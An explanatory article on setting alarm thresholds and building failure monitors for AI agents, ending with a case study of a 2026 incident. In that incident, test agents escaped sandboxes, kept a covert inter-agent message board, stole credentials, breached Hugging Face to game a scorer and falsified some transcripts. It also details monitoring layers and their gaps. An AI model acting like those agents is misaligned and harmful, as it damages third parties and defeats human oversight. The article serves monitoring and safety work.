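Certification keeps false alarms within a budget, but somebody still has to choose it. In the simplest case, every alarm leads to a review that costs r, and reviewing a harmful run prevents a loss of B. An alarm is then worth raising if the probability of harm is above r ÷ B. With a review cost of $20 and a preventable loss of $5,000, the cut-off is 0.4%.

This test applies to the weakest alarms, the ones added by lowering the threshold, rather than to the average alarm. Suppose a lower threshold raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% and the share of harmful runs caught from 70% to 90%. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the change adds 20 real alarms and 3,996 false ones per 100,000 runs. Only 0.5% of these extra alarms are real, compared with 1.8% of all alarms at the lower threshold. The extra alarms are barely worth raising at these prices, and would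 not be if a review cost $30.

Earlier alarms may justify a lower threshold if they let the operator prevent more of the loss. The lead time gained by lowering the threshold depends on the monitor. For CUSUM, allowing ten times as many false alarms shortens the detection delay by only a fixed number of readings.

Catching the last few hazards can greatly increase false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) sets thresholds for image-based detectors by the share of fires they may miss. With a 5% limit, false-alarm rates were 1.2% to 3.0%. Lowering the limit to 1% raised the rates for two detectors to 19% and 22% under a rule that ignored small objects in the image. Some of the hardest images showed only a distant fire or a thin plume of smoke, so the threshold had to be almost zero to catch them.

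### Do frequent false alarms make people slower?

The calculation above assumes that people review every alarm equally well, but they may respond more slowly, or not at all, when most alarms need no action. Hospitals call this *alarm fatigue*. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. No action was needed for 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99% of those on the general ward. Many of these alarms were accurate, since a monitor can correctly report a brief change that needs no treatment.

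Bonafide and colleagues then measured how long nurses outside the room took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm. They grouped the alarms by how many unnecessary ones the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours, and used a statistical model to estimate the typical response time.

| Unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
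|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

If a child in intensive care needed help within six minutes, the typical nurse's response would be fast enough in the first group but too slow in the last. But the study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, so it cannot show that the alarms themselves slowed the nurses down.

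Nurses also respond faster to critical alarms. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that in a later study at the same hospital, nurses reached the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. The median for all alarms was 10.4 minutes.

Evidence from air traffic control suggests otherwise. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts about aircraft on course to come too close together. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers at high-altitude control centres did not respond to 62% of such alerts,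 and none of those cases led to an operational error.

Controllers watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so they can judge an alert against what they already know. A nurse outside the room has less information, and the text messages in the 2015 study gave only the room number and the word "monitor". False alarms may therefore do more harm when the alarm is a person's main source of information, though neither study tested this. Someone supervising hundreds of AI agents would be in that position.

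### Is a more sensitive alarm always safer?

A more sensitive alarm detects more hazards, but the people responding to it may stop fewer of them. The monitor discussed earlier catches 70 of 100 harmful runs at its stricter threshold and 90 at its looser one. If reviewers deal with 95% of real alarms in time at the stricter threshold, they stop 66 or 67 harmful runs. If the additional false alarms at the looser threshold reduce that share to 70%, they stop only 63.

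In a laboratory experiment, students whose alarm often went off falsely were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*). The 32 students in the experiment steered a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. The alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without one. Students with this alarm also did worse than a group whose alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures but never raised a false one. Half of all trials contained a failure, so the experiment did not involve a rare hazard.

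*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) reports an experiment comparing alarms with low and high thresholds and alarms with three or four levels of urgency. People using the high-threshold alarm missed the fewest hazards, even though that alarm missed more by itself.

Staff may also switch off an oversensitive system. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's radar had a system to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, staff had restricted it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar because of frequent nuisance alerts. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) adds that they meant this to be temporary, but it had been in force since February 1995.

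Without the restriction, the system would have raised an alarm 64 seconds before the crash. The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces the accident investigators' conclusion that this was enough time for controllers to warn the crew and for the crew to avoid the hill. The investigators attributed the crash mainly to the crew's errors but named the restriction as a contributing factor. The FAA adjusted the system and restored it 17 days after the crash, although it still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

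### Reducing false alarms without raising the threshold

A monitor can delay its alarm briefly in case the reading returns to normal. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports 565,413 alarms from the monitors of 49 babies in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. It cites earlier research in which a 15-second delay cut the number of alarms by 70%. Such a delay shortens the lead time of every real alarm by 15 seconds, which may be acceptable for a slow decline but not for a sudden one.

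Operators of AI agents can use a second check to filter alarms before a person sees them. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note that cybersecurity analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more closely than low-stakes ones, such as an agent that summarises meeting notes. They also describe how Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers for harmful output from 23% to about 1% by running a check that uses little computation on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first check flagged.

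In the example with one harmful run in 1,000, suppose a second check confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones. Reviewers would receive 81 real alarms and about 250 false ones per 100,000 runs, so about a quarter of the alarms would be real, up from 1.8%. The gain is smaller if both checks tend to flag the same harmless runs, which may happen if they use the same record. The second check also takes time, and an agent that keeps working in the meantime may complete the harmful action before anyone sees the alarm.

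## How well can monitors predict that an AI agent will fail?

A threshold works only as well as the score it is applied to. For an AI agent, that score must be computed only from the record so far and must rise before the task fails.

AI agents leave an unusually complete record. After each step, a monitor can use the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and any reasoning it wrote out. An operator who runs the model on their own computers can also use its internal values, or activations. As Gao notes, activations contain no information beyond the text the model has read, but activation probes still warned of repetition loops more often than simple rules that used the text.

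Most agent benchmarks evaluate only the finished run. By then the agent may have sent a refund or deleted a file. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a team of agents, the others may also have accepted one agent's mistake and built on it. But final evaluations are easy to collect, and several monitors are trained only on them.

### How PrefixGuard scores a run

PrefixGuard, the monitor from the phone-repair example, is one of these. Huang and colleagues describe how it works in the September 2026 version of their paper.

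A program turns each step into a record with fixed fields, such as the action, the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. A language model sets the rules for extracting these fields once for each benchmark, using twelve sample steps from its logs, so the monitor needs no language model while it runs. The program then converts each record into 4,096 numbers that reflect which words and word pairs the record contains.

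A small network sorts each step into one of 16 event types (32 for one benchmark). It learns the types themselves during training to help predict failure, so one type may cover several different tools. A recurrent network then keeps a running summary of the events and updates the estimated risk of failure after each one. Because of this summary, an event's effect on the estimate can depend on what came before it. For example, a second attempt at a repair may raise the estimate more than the first.

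Each version of the monitor has a warning horizon H. In training, step t of a run with T steps gets the label

1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise.

The failed phone repair took 20 steps. With a horizon of three, steps 17 to 20 get the label 1 and steps 1 to 16 get 0, although the repair had gone wrong before step 17. With an unlimited horizon, all 20 steps get 1, including the correct diagnosis at the start, so neither set of labels marks where the mistake happened.

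### Recall and lead on four benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on about 62,000 recorded runs, divided into separate sets for training, calibration and testing. The tasks involved websites (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), a mixture of specialist skills (SkillsBench) and the command line (TerminalBench). They set each threshold to give false alarms on a nominal 10% of successful runs. *Recall*, the share of failed runs that the monitor flagged before the last step, ranged from 56% on WebArena to 93% on τ²-Bench, averaged over the horizons.

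Lead is the share of the run remaining when the monitor raises an alarm. The failed phone repair, flagged at step 13 of 20, has a lead of 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35, and a failure without an alarm counts as zero. PrefixGuard's average lead was 0.15 to 0.39, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for the older methods tested. One of those methods flagged every failed run on three benchmarks, but its average lead was only 0.04 to 0.08, so most of its alarms came just before the end.

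| Benchmark | Horizon (steps) | Recall | Lead | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 | 51% | 0.04 | 7% |
| | 9 | 55% | 0.10 | 7% |
| | Unlimited | 66% | 0.40 | 9% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 | 100% | 0.17 | 12% |
| | 15 | 86% | 0.38 | 11% |
| | Unlimited | 88% | 0.55 | 11% |
| SkillsBench | 3 | 74% | 0.06 | 9% |
| | 24 | 55% | 0.27 | 8% |
| | Unlimited | 70% | 0.56 | 10% |

A longer horizon always increased the lead, but on τ²-Bench and SkillsBench it often reduced recall. Huang and colleagues explain that a long horizon makes the labels noisier because it marks many steps as risky when they are still far from the failure. On WebArena, recall rose with the horizon, but the three-step version had almost no lead (0.04, or about a third of a step in a run of average length).

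This lead is the fraction of the run that remains after the alarm, not the time between the alarm and the mistake. An alarm at step 13 of 20 has a lead of 0.35 even if the agent had already sent a refund to the wrong account at step 5.

Failures were also common in these benchmarks. A third of the τ²-Bench runs failed, so about 80% of the unlimited version's alarms there were correct. If only one run in a hundred had failed, about 8% of its alarms would have been correct.

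The training data included other attempts at every task in the test set, so a monitor with an unlimited horizon could do well partly by recognising tasks that agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues have not measured its performance on unseen tasks or agents.

### Tracing an alarm back to the agent's actions

An operator cannot tell from a risk score alone what to inspect, so PrefixGuard also builds a finite-state model, which maps the paths that runs take through the event types. The algorithm starts with a tree that has a branch for every sequence of events in the training runs. It merges two branches if the difference between their failure rates could be due to chance, and if the same is true after each event that can follow both.

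The finished maps had between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark. Their score for ranking risky steps above safe ones was about 91% of the recurrent network's. In the phone example, the failed run enters a state with a risk of 0.965 at step 13 and returns to it at step 19 after more failed repairs. The successful run moves to a low-risk state instead. An engineer can compare what the two agents did where the runs diverged.

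The explanation costs some accuracy. A recurrent network that received the step records directly, without event types, scored 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher.

Engineers can also check the map against written rules. Huang and colleagues checked five rules of a simulated shop, such as changing an order only while its status allows it. They found violations in 19 of 94 failed runs and in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had marked as successful. A monitor trained on the benchmark's final verdicts learns to treat those 21 runs as harmless.

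### ProbGuard and the unattended stove

*ProbGuard* starts from a specified danger instead of a final verdict. In its example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An engineer picks the relevant yes-or-no facts, which here are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often each state followed each other state in recorded runs, then adds one to the count for every possible move so that a rare move missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero. These counts produce a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one.

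The monitor uses the chain to calculate V(s), the probability of staying safe from state s onwards:

V(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

V is 0 in the unsafe state and 1 once the task has ended safely. Suppose that, with the stove on, a robot in the kitchen stays there with probability 0.6 per step, turns off the stove and finishes with probability 0.3, and leaves with probability 0.1. A robot outside stays away with probability 0.3, returns with probability 0.5 and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.2. If K is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and A the probability from outside, then

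K = 0.6K + 0.3 + 0.1A and A = 0.3A + 0.5K,

so K is 0.91 and A is 0.65. A monitor that intervenes below 0.7 acts when the robot leaves the kitchen. One that intervenes below 0.95 acts as soon as the stove is on.

In this chain, A is 0.65 whether the robot left one minute ago or nine, because the chain keeps no history. Engineers can add states that track how long the robot has been away, but then they need more recorded runs to estimate the probabilities of all the moves.

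In tests on simulated household tasks, ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 recorded runs per task. When the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 41% | 59% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
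| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but it also prevented 82% of the completions. About 87% of runs ended with neither an unsafe outcome nor a completion. Stopping 87% of runs at random would have prevented about 87% of each, so the monitor was only a little better than chance at choosing which runs to stop. The gap was wider at a threshold of 0.7, which prevented 87% of the unsafe outcomes and 66% of the completions. Warning the agent worked much better, preventing 65% of the unsafe outcomes and only 20% of the completions.

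The same method gave warnings in a driving simulator, where the driving software used no language model. The test included seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and a separate set of safe drives for measuring false alarms.

| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
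| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

The warning of 38.7 seconds is not evidence that the monitor can predict failure, because at that threshold it also flagged every safe drive. The results at a threshold of 0.3 are more impressive, although in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the failure.

### Finding the decisive error

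PrefixGuard and ProbGuard estimate what will happen to a run, but not where it went wrong. Zhang and colleagues define the *decisive error* as the earliest step at which a correction could have turned the failure into a success. They collected about 2,300 runs by teams of agents working on mathematics, programming and research questions. To create failures with a known error, they replaced one step of a successful run with a faulty one, let the agents continue and kept the run if it failed. For failures that occurred on their own, several language models proposed and checked where the error was, so those labels are less certain.

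Zhang and colleagues' monitor, AgentForesight-7B, is a 7-billion-parameter language model that reads the run after every step and outputs "continue" or "alarm". They first trained it on pairs of otherwise identical records, one that included the decisive error and one that stopped just before it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for identifying the right step and the responsible agent, with partial credit for a nearby step.

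In the test, AgentForesight-7B identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, identified it in 54.0% but raised false alarms on 43.2%, so most of the improvement was in fewer false alarms. On runs from a different benchmark, Who&When, AgentForesight-7B identified the right step 58% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1.

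AgentForesight-7B did worse on research questions than on mathematics or programming. In one run, an agent searching for a town returned Horwich instead of Bolton at step 3, and its manager accepted the answer. AgentForesight-7B identified the right agent but placed the error at step 5.

If the decisive error counts as the onset, even a perfect version of this monitor has zero lead time, because it should raise the alarm at the error. It can give advance warning only of the failed ending. The scores also depend on which step the monitor identifies, which may be earlier than the step at which it raises the alarm.

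Monitors often have little time to warn of a failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) found that 61% of the failures it examined ended within three steps of the decisive error, and only 7% left nine steps or more. Dubey's monitor is trained only on successful runs. It predicts each step's measurements from the earlier ones and adds up the prediction errors with CUSUM, which takes about a fifth of a millisecond per step. It caught 51% of the failures that left at least nine steps and none of those that left three or fewer. Its AUROC over all the runs was 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of failures when false alarms were limited to 5%.

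The monitor also had to be recalibrated for each agent. When Dubey fitted it to one language model's runs and applied it to another model's runs on matching tasks, its AUROC was 0.53 and it raised false alarms on 75% of successful runs. Refitting it to the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

The robot monitor that Xu and colleagues trained only on successes often raised a false alarm when a towel was new. Such false alarms are a bigger problem for robots controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These robots can attempt tasks that nobody has demonstrated to them, so they routinely encounter unfamiliar situations.

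*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from both successes and failures on several tasks and must then predict failures on others. It reads the model's internal activations. In a plot of these activations, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region. In one run, the activations entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. A small network turns the activations into a failure score, which the monitor compares with a threshold that varies over the run.

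Across four sets of simulated tests, the better of the monitor's two versions averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The score that Xu and colleagues had found most consistent reached only 0.71, even after the researchers adapted it to also use failures. The new monitor added less than a millisecond to each decision.

People also marked when each failed run went wrong. In simulation, the average alarm time was sometimes close to the average marked time or earlier, but these averages don't show how many individual failures the monitor flagged in advance. In the examples from a real robot arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip.

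### An accurate critic that made agents worse

An alarm may stop a run, alert a person or prompt the agent to change course. Prompting the agent needs no human time, but it can make an agent fail when it was about to succeed.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks not used in training. The critic could then intervene up to three times per run, whenever its predicted chance of failure was above 60%. An intervention either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. They tested both kinds with and without a correction for overconfidence. The table compares success without intervention with success under the best of these four variants.

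| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, questions that need several facts | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA, research with tools | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Intervention helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a short formula. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

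change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time without intervention (p). Intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). The net gain, pr − (1 − p)d, was 10.7 − 6.2 = 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d, intervening would lower the success rate of an agent that failed only 40% of its tasks by 29 points. The break-even failure rate is d ÷ (r + d), or 82%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before turning on automatic intervention.

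The rates r and d also include luck, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next without any intervention. Suppose an agent succeeds 11% of the time, regardless of the task. A second run of every task would appear to "disrupt" 89% of its successes and "recover" 11% of its failures, with no net change. The formula still gives the right total, but a disruption rate of 56% does not mean that the critic caused all those failures.

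On HotPotQA, nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. When an intervention undid a correct answer, the agent often abandoned that answer and started an unnecessary search. An AUROC that pools steps from whole runs can hide a monitor's poor predictions in these early steps.

Better predictions would have helped only a little. Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA was 57% without intervention. It was 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were just as frequent but came at random steps. The critic's best threshold gave 54%. A perfect critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have raised the three agents' success rates by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised them by 7 to 11 points, but this requires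 a reliable judge of finished work and doesn't help if the first attempt does something irreversible.

### Interventions that helped

Dubey got much better results by replacing predictions with checks. In these tasks, agents gathered figures with tools and reported a total. One check recalculated the total from the tool results, and another tested whether the agent had made every tool call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms on 63 correct runs. The CUSUM monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so a fairer test used 120 new runs. The checks caught 93% of failures in that test, again with no false alarms on 64 correct runs.

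Dubey then rolled flagged runs back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let the agent continue. Some of these runs would succeed on a second try by luck, so the experiment included a control group that got a fresh attempt and no other help.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Wrong runs put right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
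| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The failed check and the values it found | 36% |
| The name of the failed check only | 45% |

Telling the agent which check had failed raised overall success from 52% to 73%. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so the retries broke none and d in the formula was zero. After Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons, only this version was clearly better than a plain retry. Giving the agent more information did not help, even though about half of the more detailed messages contained the correct total.

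Checks like these need something to compare the answer with, so they cannot detect when a tool has returned a plausible but wrong number. A retry also achieves little if the tool is broken, because the agent gets the same bad result again. In a small live test of the behavioural monitor, retries rescued four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but no runs with other kinds of failure. The alarm could still save time. When a run was stuck in a loop, a circuit breaker ended it after 10 steps instead of 30.

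*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) studies tools that fail silently, for example by returning a negative price in the expected format. The monitor leaves the result in place and sends the agent a notice that names the problem and lists tools it could use to recover. In tests with deliberately introduced failures, this raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared when the list of tools was removed from the notice, so the list apparently helped the agents more than the warning did.

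Vasudev and colleagues' formula gives equal weight to recovering a task and disrupting one. That is reasonable for trivia questions but not for a household robot that might start a fire. If preventing a harmful run matters 100 times as much as avoiding a disrupted task, the break-even failure rate becomes d ÷ (100r + d). With the ALFWorld rates, it falls from 82% to 4.5%.

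## Why did early warnings not prevent the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by AI agents?

In June 2026, an alert at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, showed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test were misusing the company's internal network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

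The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can attack software. Agents must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It also left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent was responsible for most of the breach.

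### The timeline

The agents installed software packages from a shared internal service, and in May some agents began using the service to leave each other messages. The table counts back from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first returned internal data to an agent.

| Date | Event | Did staff notice at the time? | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message | No | 59 days |
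| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet and use the message board | Yes, an internal team saw both | About 45 days |
| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network | Yes, after an alert | About 14 days |
| 5 July | Heavy use by agents has brought down the package service | Yes, after an alert | 5 days 9 hours |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No | 3 days 5 hours |
| 10 July | Agents share working Hugging Face credentials | No | 19 hours |
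| 11 July | Breach of Hugging Face | No | 0 |
| 19 July | Agents use credentials oddly inside OpenAI | Yes, after an alert | 8 days 7 hours after it |

OpenAI staff therefore had one sighting and two alerts, all more than five days before the breach. The alert of 19 July came only after the breach. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

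These lead times depend on when the harm is considered to have begun. On 13 May, an agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file. If the harm is any unauthorised use of another person's account, it began about two weeks before the team noticed anything. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May activity on Hugging Face to the July breach. The 27 June alert was also late by one measure, because agents had taken administrator control of the package service the evening before.

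### Where the chain from alarm to action broke

News of the late May sighting apparently never reached the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. By then, some of their colleagues had known about the board for nearly six weeks.

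On 27 June the alert did reach responders, and they diagnosed it correctly. They traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network, but the decision that followed failed to prevent the breach.

That decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does now. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before. If most of those escapes caused no serious harm, responders had some reason to expect that this one wouldn't either. Anyone who studies only the escape that ended in a breach will overrate its warning signs. The same bias arises in studying only the ecosystems that collapsed by chance. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received.

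But even a small chance of preventing a breach could justify a pause. Suppose that pausing the test would have cost $100,000 and a breach would have cost $20 million. A pause would then have been worthwhile if it had more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the breach. These figures are invented, but plausible figures that favour continuing are hard to find, since the responders already knew that the agents were communicating and moving through the network without permission.

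The alert of 5 July led responders to take the package service offline, revoke the agents' credentials, block the known weaknesses and rebuild the service, which also erased the message board. But they treated the problem as compromised software, when the larger part of it was the agents' behaviour. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The research model had been in training while the message board and internet access were available, and its agents soon looked for replacements. The agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

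No alarm sounded for the next three days. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but it did not run them on these tests. It used them mainly on its internal coding agents and many of its training runs.

The alert of 19 July came too late for Hugging Face, but it preceded a second incident, in which agents inside OpenAI's network used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The alert sounded at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. The lead time was 2 hours 40 minutes, but the response took 5 hours 34 minutes, so the usable lead time was minus 2 hours 54 minutes.

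### Signs that investigators found afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of millions of runs for similar behaviour. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment that were supposed to be off limits. The probing sometimes solved the task, and training then rewarded it.

In the same run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. A monitor that counted every message equally would have shown almost no change.

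OpenAI began training the research model in May or June, so these trends might have given weeks of warning. But the company found them with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. A rising curve also doesn't show what level is dangerous. An engineer who saw it in June could have concluded that the model was getting worse at respecting limits, but not that it would attack another company in July.

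Another sign was available before the test began. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that had been solved. Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board. An operator could have used both facts to decide which runs to watch most closely.

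METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the nonprofit Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within hours of its first message on the evening of 8 July, and together they sent over a thousand messages. A monitor that only counted messages could have detected this burst about two days before the breach.

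The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They could already calculate the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. A monitor that looked for hostility towards Hugging Face might have found little, because the agents were trying to pass a test. Their written reasoning was still revealing. One agent described its actions as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while some others read the message board and refused to take part.

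Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

The investigation cannot establish why the early warnings failed. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response, so the account of who knew what in May and June depends on the company's own statements. They also had to rely on AI models to read most of the transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that this analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

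### OpenAI's four layers of monitoring

OpenAI had described an earlier monitoring system in March 2026. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), it reviewed the work of internal coding agents after their sessions had ended. Such a review can find misconduct only when it is too late to stop it.

On 29 October the company described a much larger system that works while agents are running. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of that announcement, sets out four layers, each of which uses more computing power on fewer cases:

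- Activation probes scan the model's internal values. OpenAI sets their thresholds low, so that they miss little and raise many false alarms.
- A language model reviews the flagged cases. It reads the agent's recent conversation, its tool use and its written reasoning, which may be becoming harder to interpret.
- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's entire history and run code in an isolated environment.
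- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The system also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, because OpenAI is still testing whether the probes can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. If the reviewer finds ten harmful cases in that sample, the probes have probably missed about 200 in total. This estimate is too low if the reviewer also misses harmful cases in the sample.

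Random review can also catch an agent that the probes miss, but it is much more likely to catch prolonged misconduct than a single harmful action, which has a 5% chance of being selected. If the misconduct is spread over 14 separately sampled pieces of activity, the reviewer has a 51% chance of seeing at least one. With 59 pieces, the chance is 95%. However, random sampling gives the reviewer much more to read. If the probes flagged 2% of all activity, the reviewer would read 6.9%, most of it from the random sample.

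In August OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. For the most severe alerts, responders should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These targets allow an hour between the finding and the pause. On 19 July, a pause after an hour would have come 1 hour 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. By October the most urgent alerts usually arrived within 15 minutes.

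The new rule about pausing may matter more than the speed. Under it, responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. They could not have called the alert false, because they had traced it to real misconduct. However, a network scan might not have counted as severe enough for the rule to apply.

False alarms limit where OpenAI can use these pages. Diario TI reports that OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for frontier training, the training of its most advanced models. For other activity, it pages staff only during working hours, and it has switched pages off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. By that description, a test such as ExploitGym would not trigger a page at night, even though the July breach began in such a test. All three of last summer's alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that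 pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

### The replay

OpenAI tested the new system on the recorded activity from July. In this test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

It is not clear which escape OpenAI counted from. The agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and an alert half an hour later would have come 76 hours before the breach. OpenAI may have counted from 9 July, when two agents gained full control inside the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox.

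Thirty hours would have been enough time in either case. Responders who took the full hour allowed by the August targets would have had 29 hours left. Even an alert held until 09:00 on Friday in San Francisco would have arrived more than 12 hours before the breach began at 21:38 that evening. The replay is good evidence that the agents' behaviour contained a recognisable signal well before the harm, and that OpenAI could have had an alarm in time if it had been running monitors like these.

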